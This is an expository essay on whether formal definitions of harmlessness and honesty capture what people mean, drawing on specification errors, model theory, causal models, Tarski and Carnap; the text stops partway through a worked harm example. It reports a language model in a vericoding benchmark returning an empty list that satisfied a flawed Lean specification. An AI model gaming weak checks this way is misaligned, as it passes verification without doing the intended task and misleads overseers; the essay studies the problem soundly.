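# Validating formal models of AI safety notions such as harmlessness and honesty

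## Why a proof about a safety definition does not validate the definition

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a precisely stated condition. Chip designers and developers of flight-control and cryptographic software already use it. Some AI researchers want to define harmlessness or honesty mathematically and then prove that a given system has the property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework for doing so, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists work of this kind among its priorities. Such a proof establishes only that the system meets the mathematical condition. It helps the people affected by the system only if the condition captures what they mean by "harmless", which the proof cannot establish.

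An informal notion is the concept people use before any formal definition, such as harm in ordinary, legal or medical speech. A formal definition is a mathematical condition proposed to represent that notion. A specification is a formal condition, built from such definitions, that a system has to meet. Verification shows that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification, while validation checks that the specification states what its writers meant. A definition is adequate to the degree that it captures the informal notion for a stated purpose.

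### A sorting program that passes

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that no element of the output is larger than the one after it. A routine that returns the empty list for every input meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements to be out of order. A proof that the routine meets the specification is correct, and a proof checker will accept it. The programmer forgot to require that the output also be a permutation of the input (the same elements, each the same number of times).

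The forgotten condition also tends to be the hardest to prove. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) reports on students who were asked to specify sorting routines and prove them correct with an automatic verifier. Every group with a consistent specification could prove that the output was sorted, but proving that it was a permutation of the input was the hardest part. Three other groups wrote inconsistent specifications, which verified vacuously because anything follows from a contradiction.

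Language models now do the same thing at scale. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models thousands of specifications and asked for a program together with a machine-checkable proof that the program meets the specification. One task, in the proof language Lean, was meant to sort a list and remove duplicates. Writing *l* for the input and *r* for the output, the specification required *r* to be in order and, for every number *x*,

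*x* ∈ *r* ⇔ (*x* ∈ *l* and *x* occurs exactly once in *r*).

If *r* is empty, both sides are false for every *x*, so the equivalence holds. The model returned the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. Any ordered selection from the input without repeats would also have passed, because the formula does not require any number in *l* to appear in *r*. A comment in the task file gave an example input with its six-number answer, which the empty list does not match. An adequate specification is easy to state. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes a reference specification for a near-identical task that requires the output to be in ascending order and to be a permutation of the deduplicated input.

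Other specifications are flawed too. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected random samples of successful outputs, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of their originals. The flawed sorting task came from CLEVER, a collection of 161 Lean problems in which *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found 16 incomplete output conditions.

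Attempting a proof exposes only about half of bad specifications, and it is less likely to expose those whose flaw makes them weaker. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited AI systems that write verified Lean code. The system built on Claude produced an accepted proof for 13 of the 17 flawed specifications whose flaw made them weaker, against 21 of the 64 with other kinds of flaw. The system built on GPT-5.4 had nearly the same figures, and the one built on Kimi showed a smaller difference in the same direction. This is to be expected, because a condition that no program can meet blocks the proof and so gets noticed, while a condition with something missing makes the proof easier. A failed proof attempt can therefore be evidence about the specification, but a successful one is very little evidence.

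### Interpretations, and why arithmetic is different

Logic gives a more exact account of what a proof leaves open. A formal language consists of symbols and rules for combining them into sentences. An interpretation gives the symbols meaning by specifying a domain of objects and, for each predicate, the set of objects it applies to. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation. For example, "For every *x* there is a *y* greater than *x*" is true of the whole numbers but false of the numbers from 0 to 9. An interpretation that makes all the axioms of a theory true is a model of that theory. A theorem holds in every model, including any that the person who wrote the axioms never thought of.

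This openness causes little trouble in arithmetic. Richard Dedekind showed in 1888 how to characterise the whole numbers with a starting element and a successor function: the starting element is not a successor, different elements have different successors, and any set that contains the starting element and the successor of each of its members contains everything. The last condition is called induction. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (Maddy and Väänänen, 2023) recounts Dedekind's worry about "alien intruders", extra elements alongside 0, 1, 2 and so on that also have successors. Induction rules them out, because the ordinary numbers already form a set of the required kind and so must be the whole domain. Any two structures that meet the conditions therefore match exactly. Pairing their starting elements, and then the successors of paired elements, gives a correspondence that,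 by induction, covers every element of both. In modern terms, second-order Peano arithmetic (second-order because it refers to sets of numbers as well as numbers) has one model up to isomorphism, and logicians call such a theory categorical.

The theorem holds for full models, in which "any set" ranges over every subset of the domain. The uniqueness argument fails for Henkin models, which need only enough subsets to satisfy the axioms of second-order logic. First-order Peano arithmetic, which quantifies only over numbers and has one induction axiom for each formula, again allows models with extra elements besides the ordinary numbers. Yet the ordinary numbers are still its intended model, and people can check a sentence against them. Suppose someone mistypes the first of the two axioms for multiplication as *x* · 0 = *x* and leaves the second, *x* · (*y* + 1) = *x* · *y* + *x*, alone. The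 resulting axioms are consistent, since they correctly describe the operation *x*(*y* + 1). Anyone who can multiply can still find the mistake, because the mistyped axiom makes 3 · 0 equal 3.

Now take an axiom for a safe robot, "harmful acts are forbidden", or in symbols

∀*a* (Harmful(*a*) → Forbidden(*a*)).

Suppose the domain is everything the robot might do, and "harmful" and "forbidden" both apply to exactly the acts performed on a Tuesday. A robot that does nothing on Tuesdays and breaks arms on Wednesdays then commits no forbidden act, even though the axiom and every theorem that follows from it are true under this interpretation.

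More axioms would only partly narrow the possible interpretations. An axiom that some act on a Wednesday is harmful, for example, introduces the symbol "Wednesday", which also needs an interpretation. In general, permuting the objects in any model's domain and changing every predicate to match leaves the same sentences true. This is not a problem in arithmetic, where only a number's place in the order matters and an isomorphic copy serves as well as the original. It is a problem for harm, where it matters a great deal which actual acts count as harmful. Even a categorical theory of harm, whose models would all be isomorphic, would not determine which acts those are.

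People would reject the Tuesday reading because it doesn't match how they use the word, but no one has written that usage down as a formal structure against which to check the axioms. The usage also has gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, meaning that in edge cases people dispute whether anybody was harmed. A milder form of this problem occurs even in list processing. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] might mean returning [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. Asking the user which result they wanted can resolve that ambiguity, but the many people who use the word "harm" disagree about what it covers.

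### Too permissive and too strict

A specification can be too permissive or too strict. Suppose *I* is the set of behaviours that people intend to allow and *S* is the set that the specification allows. The specification is too permissive if it allows something that people intend to forbid (*S* ⊄ *I*), and too strict if it forbids something that people intend to allow (*I* ⊄ *S*). It can be both at once, and it is exactly right only when *S* = *I*.

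Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give an example in which one specification is too permissive and another is too strict. The task is to return the largest position in a list at which the number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. They asked a language model for a formal specification thirty times. The most common answer, given eight times, was too permissive because it accepted −1 for every list, as well as every correct output. On the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the right output is 1, counting positions from 0, but a faulty program that stops its search one step early returns −1 and passes. Only five of the thirty answers were right. A third formula, which requires the number at the returned position to be smaller than the one before it, is too strict because it rejects the correct −1 when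 no such position exists.

Either error is easy to avoid if the other is ignored. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) notes that a specification consisting of the single word "true" also verifies; it admits everything, so it can never be too strict. Likewise, a specification that admits nothing can never be too permissive. Avoiding both errors together is difficult, and even careful readers make mistakes. Lahiri describes a specification, labelled "strong" by expert reviewers, for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every number in the output to occur in both inputs but didn't require every number found in both inputs to occur in the output, so here too the empty list passed.

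The literature has names for the two virtues, "sound" and "complete", and unfortunately attaches them in opposite ways.

| Condition | Dai and colleagues | Lahiri |
|---|---|---|
| *S* ⊆ *I* (not too permissive) | sound | complete |
| *I* ⊆ *S* (not too strict) | complete | sound |

Each usage has a rationale, but a reader who applies one paper's terms to the other will mistake a specification that allows bad behaviour for one that blocks good behaviour. The terms "too permissive" and "too strict" avoid this confusion.

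A specification of harmlessness forbids whatever the definition counts as harm, so errors in the definition reverse direction in the specification. A definition of harm that is too narrow makes the specification too permissive, and one that is too broad makes it too strict, perhaps so strict that only a system that does nothing can meet it. Because *I* has blurred edges here, these errors are clear only where people's judgements are clear. Nobody can compute *I*, either. Dai and colleagues, like Lahiri, hold that only the user can supply the intended set, but they write about short programs, with formulas over fixed domains such as integers and arrays. In that setting the symbols keep their meanings and only the formula is in doubt.

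### Causal models in three variables

Definitions of harm often compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and researchers state such comparisons in structural causal models. A model of this kind is a set of variables with equations that fix how each depends on others. Consider patients at a clinic. *L* is 1 if the patient is allergic to a certain drug, as one patient in ten is. *D* is 1 if the doctor gives her the drug, and *R* is 1 if she has an allergic reaction. The doctor knows who is allergic, so the equations are

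*D* = 1 − *L*
*R* = *D* × *L*.

*L* has no equation of its own; factors outside the model set its value. The doctor gives the drug only to patients who tolerate it, so no patient who receives it has a reaction, that is, P(*R* = 1 | *D* = 1) = 0.

An intervention replaces an equation. To find what would happen if the clinic gave the drug to everybody, we replace *D* = 1 − *L* with *D* = 1 and keep the other equations unchanged. Then *R* = *L*, and one patient in ten reacts, so P(*R* = 1 | do(*D* = 1)) = 0.1, where "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation.

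A counterfactual asks about a particular case that has already happened. For example, would a patient who did not get the drug have reacted if she had? *D* = 0 implies that *L* = 1. Keeping *L* fixed and setting *D* to 1 gives *R* = 1, with certainty. The same two equations have now given 0, 0.1 and 1 for three questions that all sound like "how likely is a reaction with the drug?" A definition of harm must specify which question it uses, and the section on harm discusses the consequences of that choice. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition that adds to such a model a utility for each outcome and a default level to compare it with.

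### Guaranteed Safe AI

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The framework needs a world model because people mostly care about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only check how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, and whether advice injures someone depends on much more than its wording.

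Let π be the system's policy, the rule by which it picks actions given its past observations and actions, and let *m* be the world model. The safety specification is a function ψ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, *m*). The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. This framework does not constrain what ψ measures. ψ could give 1 to policies that are idle on Tuesdays and 0 to all others, which has nothing to do with safety, and still have the right mathematical type. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation, but people have to do that work, and the verifier plays no part in it.

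They treat errors in the world model more fully than errors in the specification ψ. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy proved safe relative to it should stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that is about 37%. They give no similar bound for the chance that ψ misstates what people meant. They allow several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, which guards against a mistake in any one of them, but someone still has to judge whether the right candidates are in the set.

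Their ladder of specifications has eight levels:

| Level | What serves as the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges, going by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A natural-language text that a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal conditions for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | A logical formula whose terms include learned neural components, standing for human concepts |
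| 5 | Formal conditions that AI composes from parts, with humans auditing every part |
| 6 | Hand-written formal conditions for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The ladder ranks approaches by how much safety each would grant if it succeeded, so a level describes the form and ambition of a specification but not whether it is adequate. A level 6 condition with a hole like the one in the sorting task is still a level 6 condition. Level 1 is closest to the informal notion because people apply the notion directly, but that also leaves nothing to prove. Engineers already work at level 3, with conditions such as "the robot never enters this region". Harmlessness and honesty in general belong at higher levels, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They add that an easily measured stand-in for harm may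 match actual harm in normal situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the stand-in. The section on searching for loopholes covers the dispute over whether the whole approach can work.

Language models have not so far made translation from natural language into logic reliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, concludes that automatic translation mostly produces well-formed formulas but often gets the meaning wrong, so proofs based on it risk false assurance.

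### Two links to check

A machine can be proved "harmless" and still harm people, because the proof does not establish that the formal definition matches the informal notion or that the terms of the definition match the real system.

The clinic example shows how they can fail separately. Suppose the specification requires that no patient ever has *R* = 1, and an automated prescriber follows the rule *D* = 1 − *L*. The proof takes one line, since *R* = (1 − *L*) × *L*, which is 0 whether *L* is 0 or 1. Suppose the prescriber reads *L* from a field in the patient's record that shows 0 when nobody has asked about allergies. The proof is valid and the definition may be exactly what doctors and patients want, but an allergic patient whom nobody asked gets the drug. Suppose instead that the records are perfect, and the prescriber gives the drug to a patient who tolerates it but has refused it.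 Every term refers to what it should, but the definition omits something that many people would call a harm.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) describes a hypothetical device that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of acceptable histories of inputs and outputs, and blocks any action that does not conform. The device is comparatively easy to verify. But the histories are strings of symbols, and the rules depend on what those symbols stand for in the real system, so any change to the agent's sensors or actuators would require new rules. Jilk also observes that it is easy to prove that an agent which outputs no actions conforms, a case that parallels the empty list.

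This link is harder to establish for honesty than for harm, because definitions of honesty refer to what a system believes, and someone has to specify what in a neural network counts as a belief. The two links also need different evidence. People's judgments about cases help show whether a definition of harm is adequate, but not whether a database field records allergies, which someone has to check at the clinic.

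## Writing down what the definition must capture

To judge whether a formal definition captures harm, people need a description of harm that they wrote before the definition. Otherwise they can only compare the definition with itself. The logician Alfred Tarski, who defined truth for formal languages, wanted a definition that would "catch hold of the actual meaning of an old notion" (Tarski 1944, *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*). He therefore set out to describe the notion first, precisely enough for anyone to check whether the definition had succeeded.

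### Choosing a sense, a purpose and a judge

Suppose a pharmacy's chat assistant tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. If she takes that dose and damages her liver, the reply has harmed her. If she reads the packet and ignores the reply, it put her at risk but did her no harm. If the reply also insults her, it is offensive whether or not she follows the advice. People call all of these "harmful", and AI researchers often group them together. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites a proposal that safety benchmarks should include offensive language and hate speech. But a formula for harm has to include what happened to the person, a formula for risk needs probabilities, and a formula for offensiveness may need only the words and their reader.

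Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, where risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. On this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury with severity 100 equals a one-in-ten chance of an injury with severity 1, since both products are 0.1, though the people at risk may not regard them as equal. Habli also points out that surgeons deliberately cause physical harm when they make an incision, and that the expected benefit may justify it. If a definition counts the incision as harm, it cannot also require a surgical robot to do no harm, and if it doesn't, it needs a way to distinguish a justified cut from an unjustified one.

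Whether a definition should cover actual harm or the risk of harm depends on its purpose. A hospital that counts injuries can wait to see what happened to each patient, but a filter that blocks dangerous replies has to act before any harm occurs. The context of use also matters, because the same sentence about drug doses may be safe for a pharmacist and dangerous for a child. Habli notes that developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid specifying this context, which makes the likelihood of harm much harder to assess.

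A description of the target should also state whose judgement counts and what happens when the judges disagree. Competent speakers of English can say whether a broken arm is a harm, but knowing the language does not tell them how much risk a patient should accept. Habli asks "unacceptable to whom?" and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust such as regulators, to take part in the decision.

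Tarski made similar choices. People apply "true" to beliefs, sentences and propositions, and he chose sentences, always relative to a particular language. Among the philosophical conceptions of truth he chose Aristotle's, on which it is true to say of what is that it is.

Someone writing a definition may keep finding ambiguities as they look harder. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) recounts that the logician Georg Kreisel thought a few basic distinctions were often enough to get decisive results. His examples were notions such as logical validity, for which he gave a squeezing argument (one that places an informal notion between two formal conditions that are provably equivalent). These examples give little reason to expect that a few distinctions will be enough for harm.

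### Tarski's test for a definition of truth

Tarski's test starts from an observation about single sentences. The sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The general pattern is

(T) *X* is true if, and only if, *p*,

where a sentence replaces *p* and a name of that sentence replaces *X*. A definition of truth for a language is materially adequate if every equivalence of this form, one for each sentence of the language, follows from it. Tarski called this criterion Convention T, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*.

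For a language with only two sentences, "snow is white" and "grass is red", a suitable definition is easy to write: *X* is true if and only if either *X* is "snow is white" and snow is white, or *X* is "grass is red" and grass is red. If *X* is "snow is white", the second alternative is false because the two sentences are different, which leaves the required equivalence. A language with infinitely many sentences needs a more general method, but the definition must pass the same test.

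The test is powerful because any two definitions that pass it agree on which sentences are true. If True₁ and True₂ both pass, then for any sentence, True₁(*X*) holds if and only if *p*, and *p* holds if and only if True₂(*X*).

Harm has no such pattern. For truth, the right-hand side of the equivalence is the sentence itself. To complete "this reply harmed Ana if and only if …", someone has to say what makes a reply harmful, which the definition was supposed to settle. An author can list verdicts on particular cases, but the list will be finite, and two definitions that agree on every listed case may disagree on others.

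Tarski also found that reasonable requirements can contradict each other. Let *s* be the sentence "*s* is not true". Its equivalence is then that *s* is true if and only if *s* is not true. He kept the equivalences and the laws of logic, but limited the scope to languages that cannot express claims about the truth of their own sentences. Requirements on harm can also conflict. One judge may insist that causing serious distress is always harm, and another that a truthful answer to a user's own question never is. If a user asks about their illness and is seriously distressed to learn that it is fatal, the answer is harm under the first requirement but not under the second, so no definition can meet both until somebody drops one or narrows its scope.

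### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap allowed more departure from ordinary usage. He called his method explication: replacing a vague concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. The author first clarifies the explicandum by saying which uses of the word matter, and then looks for an explicatum that does well on four requirements:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one for the intended purposes.
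- Exactness: clear rules govern its use, if possible within an exact language.
- Fruitfulness: it supports general laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other requirements allow.

Zoologists' concept of a fish illustrates the trade-off. It excludes whales, which many people used to call fish, but zoologists can make far more true generalizations about fish in the newer sense than about everything that swims in the sea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that the old and new concepts need not apply to exactly the same things, and quotes Carnap's remark that "considerable differences are permitted". It adds that he did not mean his list to be exhaustive or to give necessary and sufficient conditions.

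This freedom is risky when the definition goes into a safety proof. "Death within thirty days" is exact and simple, and it supports useful statistics about hospitals. But if harm were defined this way, an assistant whose advice blinds people would pass as harmless. Carnap's list sets no limit on how much similarity an author may give up for simplicity, so the author has to decide based on the definition's purpose. If the purpose is to protect users, the author should write down every kind of harm that the definition leaves out, since each omission makes the specification more permissive.

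### Judging a formula by its inferences

Logicians often translate sentences into formulas, but Baumgartner and Lampert (2008) observed that they rarely give reasons why a translation is adequate. Peregrin and Svoboda (2013), in *Criteria for logical formalization*, argue that the reasons should come from inferences. Their 2017 book states two main principles. The principle of reliability requires that people accept, in ordinary language, every argument that the formula makes valid. By the principle of ambitiousness, a formula is better if it makes more of the accepted arguments valid. Nobody can check every argument, so in practice the author checks a sample, and the result is more trustworthy if the sample is large and varied.

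Take the argument "every user is a person, so any reply that harms a user harms a person". An author might write "*x* harms a user" as a single predicate, *U*(*x*), and "*x* harms a person" as another, *P*(*x*). Then the conclusion, ∀*x* (*U*(*x*) → *P*(*x*)), does not follow from the premise that every user is a person, because the formulas have no predicate in common. It does follow if harm is a relation between a reply and someone it harms:

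∀*x* (∃*y* (User(*y*) ∧ Harms(*x*, *y*)) → ∃*y* (Person(*y*) ∧ Harms(*x*, *y*))).

If a reply harms some user, that user is a person, so the reply harms a person. Ambitiousness therefore favours the relation.

Reliability rules out other formulas. If "the reply harmed Ben" means only that Ben was worse off after the reply than before it, then "Ben caught flu the day after he read the reply" would nearly prove that the reply harmed him, and nobody would accept that argument.

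An argument that comes out invalid is weaker evidence against a formula, because the fault may lie in how the author translated the other sentences. The philosopher Georg Brun gives an example whose premises are "If all tigers are stripy, then no tiger lacks stripes" and "No tiger lacks stripes", and whose conclusion is "All tigers are stripy". If *p* stands for "all tigers are stripy" and *q* for "no tiger lacks stripes", the argument has the form "if *p* then *q*; *q*; therefore *p*", which is a well-known fallacy. If the translation instead uses predicates for "tiger" and "stripy", the argument is valid, because the second premise alone implies the conclusion.

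Reinmuth (2020), in *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, objects that the two principles cannot separate formulas that are logically equivalent but different in structure. Consider the sentences "every horse that has a head is an animal that has that head" and "every horse that has a head is an animal that has a head". Natural translations of them are

∀*x*∀*y* ((Horse(*y*) ∧ Head(*x*, *y*)) → (Animal(*y*) ∧ Head(*x*, *y*)))

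∀*x* ((Horse(*x*) ∧ ∃*y* Head(*y*, *x*)) → (Animal(*x*) ∧ ∃*y* Head(*y*, *x*))),

where Head(*x*, *y*) means that *x* is a head of *y*. The formulas are equivalent, and replacing one with the other never changes whether an argument is valid. The principles therefore allow either formula for both sentences. Someone who uses one formula for both can then "prove" that the sentences are equivalent by repeating the premise as the conclusion, when showing the equivalence should take some work. Reinmuth's remedy is to look at derivations as well as at premises and conclusions, because the two formulas allow different single steps.

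This objection is only a limited problem for a safety specification. Equivalent formulas allow the same behaviour, so choosing the wrong one cannot make the specification too permissive or too strict, though it can make the formula harder for a reviewer to match with the English.

Reinmuth raises a further problem that is more serious here, because it concerns formulas that are not equivalent. People may accept an inference only because of what they already know about its subject. For example, they may infer from "every head of a horse is a head of an animal" that if Batu is the head of a horse called Fury, then Fury is an animal, but only because they already know that horses are animals. The same pattern leads from "every child of a mother is a child of a father" to the false conclusion that if Martha is a mother and Rachel is her child, then Martha is a father. A formula whose structure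 makes the first inference valid can therefore seem reliable until someone tests it on a different subject. The sample of arguments about harm should include some in which background knowledge does not already guarantee the conclusion.

### When a judgement and a definition clash

Sooner or later a definition will conflict with the judges' verdict on some case, and either the definition or the judgement has to change. Nelson Goodman described how rules of logic can be justified by adjusting rules and judgements to fit each other, and John Rawls later applied this process to moral principles. If the process ends, it ends in reflective equilibrium, where the general principles and the particular judgements agree. Peregrin and Svoboda regard the search for a good formalisation as a search for this equilibrium.

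To use this as a rule, an author needs to say whether the definition or the judgement should change when they conflict. The definition should change when the judgement is firm, meaning that judges who have not seen the definition agree on the judgement and keep to it when someone rewords the case. The judgement should change when the judges hold it weakly and it conflicts with others they hold firmly. If neither condition holds, the case is disputed and should not count for or against the definition.

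Suppose a definition counts a reply as harmful whenever it leaves the user worse off in any way than no reply would have. The assistant correctly tells a customer that the shop has sold out of her favourite throat sweets, and she is briefly disappointed. All the judges say this is not harm, so the definition has to change, perhaps by limiting the kinds of loss that count. The definition does not count the reply to the customer who ignored the dangerous dose as harmful, but two judges at first say it is. They also firmly hold that a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has endangered people without injuring them. On reflection, they reclassify the reply as a risk, and the definition stays the same.

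One objection to revising both definitions and judgements is that it lets an author excuse any failure. The author can dismiss a counterexample by calling the judgement behind it confused, or keep adding exceptions until the definition matches every known case but is unreliable for new ones. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) use theorem provers to help formalise philosophical arguments. In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, they invoke reflective equilibrium only for illustration because they want clear criteria for when to stop. They also describe the informal concept as changing during formalisation, because people learn more about it and change their minds.

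The author can partly meet the objection by limiting revisions and recording the limits in advance, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they see its results. The author could agree to overrule at most two clear judgements, publish a reason for each, and let the judges decide whether the reason is good. The author would also record every exception added to the definition. Held-out cases, which the author doesn't see until the definition is finished, make exceptions less useful because nobody can write an exception for an unknown case. These limits make excuses easier to spot and harder to make, but they don't help if the judges share a mistake.

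### When the notion itself shifts

A fixed definition can also become inadequate as the concept it defines widens. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. A concept widens vertically when it comes to include milder cases, and horizontally when it takes in new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for instance, researchers used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. The term later came to include unrepeated acts (vertical) and the behaviour of adults at work (horizontal).

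Fearnley and Habli argue that as people have applied "safety" to AI, the term has widened both horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to milder harms. Their baseline is safety engineering, which has mainly dealt with unacceptable risks to human health, property and the environment. The horizontal extensions include biased outputs and influence on democracy, which the UK government's AI Safety Institute counted as relevant to safety, and human extinction, which other organisations include. In a vertical extension, researchers now propose to test language models for their effects on users' emotional wellbeing, whereas engineers used to consider only severe psychological injury.

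Fearnley and Habli's quotations from policy documents and research papers show that many people now use the word broadly. They did not count uses over time, so the quotations do not show how fast the change happened or how many people have adopted the broader sense. Their baseline also comes from an older, neighbouring profession, so some of the difference may be between two groups of speakers rather than between two dates. They acknowledge that they are considering both kinds of change, and they take no position on whether the widening is good overall.

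When people widen their notion of harm, for whatever reason, a proof that a system meets the old specification stays valid but may no longer show that the system is harmless. Let *S* again be the behaviour that the specification allows and *I* the behaviour that people intend to allow. If people begin to count emotional dependence as harm, *I* shrinks and *S* stays the same, so a specification that was exactly right becomes too permissive. Rewriting the definition to follow the new usage would fix the mismatch, but the old proof would not cover the new definition. An author can at least date the description of the target, name the kinds of harm it covers, and claim only that the system avoids those.

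### A list for "this assistant does not harm its user"

The following list is for the pharmacy assistant. Its author would agree it with the judges before writing any formula.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether a proof about the assistant justifies telling customers "it will not harm you" |
| Scope | Text replies to adult customers who ask about medicines for themselves; harm to other people needs a separate list |
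| Sense | Actual damage to the user's bodily health, or severe psychological injury, that a reply causes; risk and offensiveness need separate lists |
| Judges | Three pharmacists and six customers, none of whom has seen the definition; a case is clear if at least eight of the nine agree |
| Date | October 2026, with a review every year |
| Harm 1 | The reply gives double the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. The user takes it and damages her liver. |
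| Harm 2 | The user mentions an aspirin allergy. The reply recommends aspirin, and she has a severe reaction. |
| Harm 3 | The reply tells a user to stop the antibiotic that her doctor prescribed for an infected cut. The cut heals in five weeks instead of one. |
| No harm 1 | The reply gives the correct opening hours. The user catches a cold from her brother the next day. |
| No harm 2 | The reply gives double the maximum dose. The user checks the packet and ignores the reply. |
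| No harm 3 | The reply declines to identify a rash and gives a doctor's number. The doctor treats the rash promptly. |
| Disputed 1 | The user asks whether her symptoms could mean cancer. A truthful and tactful reply leaves her unable to sleep for a month. |
| Disputed 2 | The reply recommends the best available medicine and mentions its rare side effect. The user suffers the side effect. |
| Disputed 3 | The user asks only about the price of a medicine. The reply does not mention that it reacts badly with another she has bought, and she falls ill. |
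| Must follow | From "the reply harmed Ana" and "Ana is a customer": "the reply harmed a customer" |
| Must follow | From "the reply harmed Ana": "Ana suffered physical damage or severe psychological injury" |
| Must not follow | From "Ana was less healthy after the reply than before": "the reply harmed Ana" |
| Must not follow | From "the reply was true": "the reply did not harm Ana" |
| Must not follow | From "the reply helped Ben more than it hurt Ana": "the reply did not harm Ana" |
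| Held-out cases | Twenty clear cases, with verdicts, which a pharmacist outside the project keeps until the definition is final |

No harm 2 is a serious fault in the assistant, but it is on the list to make sure the definition distinguishes risk from harm. A separate specification has to catch the fault. The definition may classify the disputed cases either way, but its author has to state the verdicts and give reasons. The list doesn't specify the baseline against which a harmed user is worse off. Published definitions of harm differ on this, and philosophers have devised harder cases than these to test them.

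Even so, the list rules out a simple proposal. Suppose a reply harms the user if and only if her health is worse six weeks later than it was just before the reply. In Harm 3 the cut has healed by then, so the reply counts as harmless and the specification is too permissive. If the cold in No harm 1 turns into a cough that lasts two months, the reply about opening hours counts as harmful, and the specification is too strict. The proposal also makes the first forbidden inference valid, at least for a six-week interval.

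The held-out cases might include these:

- The reply tells a user to crush a slow-release tablet. She absorbs the whole dose at once and collapses. (Harm)
- The reply tells an epileptic user that she no longer needs her tablets. She stops taking them and has a seizure. (Harm)
- The reply correctly advises sunscreen. The user doesn't buy any and burns. (No harm)
- The reply gets the user's name wrong but the dose right. Her headache goes away. (No harm)

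Anyone who reads these cases before writing a definition can no longer use them as held-out cases. Once an author has used a held-out case to repair a definition, that case moves to the main list and the pharmacist has to supply a new one.

Passing twenty held-out cases is modest evidence that a definition is right. If a definition is wrong about one clear case in ten and the pharmacist draws the cases at random, it still passes all twenty with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Reducing that probability below 5% takes 29 cases, or 299 if the definition is wrong about one case in a hundred. In practice people make up cases instead of drawing them at random, and they tend to think of familiar ones, so these figures are only a rough guide to how little a short list can rule out.

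## Testing definitions of harm against cases

Cases can test a definition only if it gives a definite answer on each one. Two definitions of harm published in 2022 are exact enough for that, and the papers that propose them work through the cases philosophers have used against earlier attempts. Both compare what happened to a person with something better that could have happened, but one measures harm against a default action and the other against a default level of welfare.

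### Harm measured against a default action

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The meaning of "without it" depends on the question. Researchers measure a drug's harm by comparing it with a placebo, but to decide whether a doctor was negligent, it is more natural to compare her decision with standard care. Richens and colleagues therefore ask the modeller to name a default action *ā* for the comparison.

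Suppose an agent took action *a* in circumstances *x*, and the person's outcome was *y*. Let *U* be her utility, and let *Y*(*ā*) be the outcome she would have had under the default action. With finitely many outcomes, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*(*ā*) = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes *y*′ that she might have had instead. Each term multiplies the probability of such an outcome, given everything that did happen, by the utility she lost by not having it. The maximum turns negative losses into 0, so that a chance of having gained can't cancel a chance of having lost. Averaging *h* over the outcomes that an action may produce gives its expected harm.

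One test case is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a method that compares only survival rates cannot distinguish between them.

To compute the harm, Richens and colleagues assume that three traits occur independently in patients. Half of patients are robust, meaning they recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 survives if she is robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 survives if she is not allergic. Survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment. The expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies under the treatment but would have lived without it.

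- Treatment 1: a patient who dies is not robust, so she would have died anyway. The expected harm is 0.
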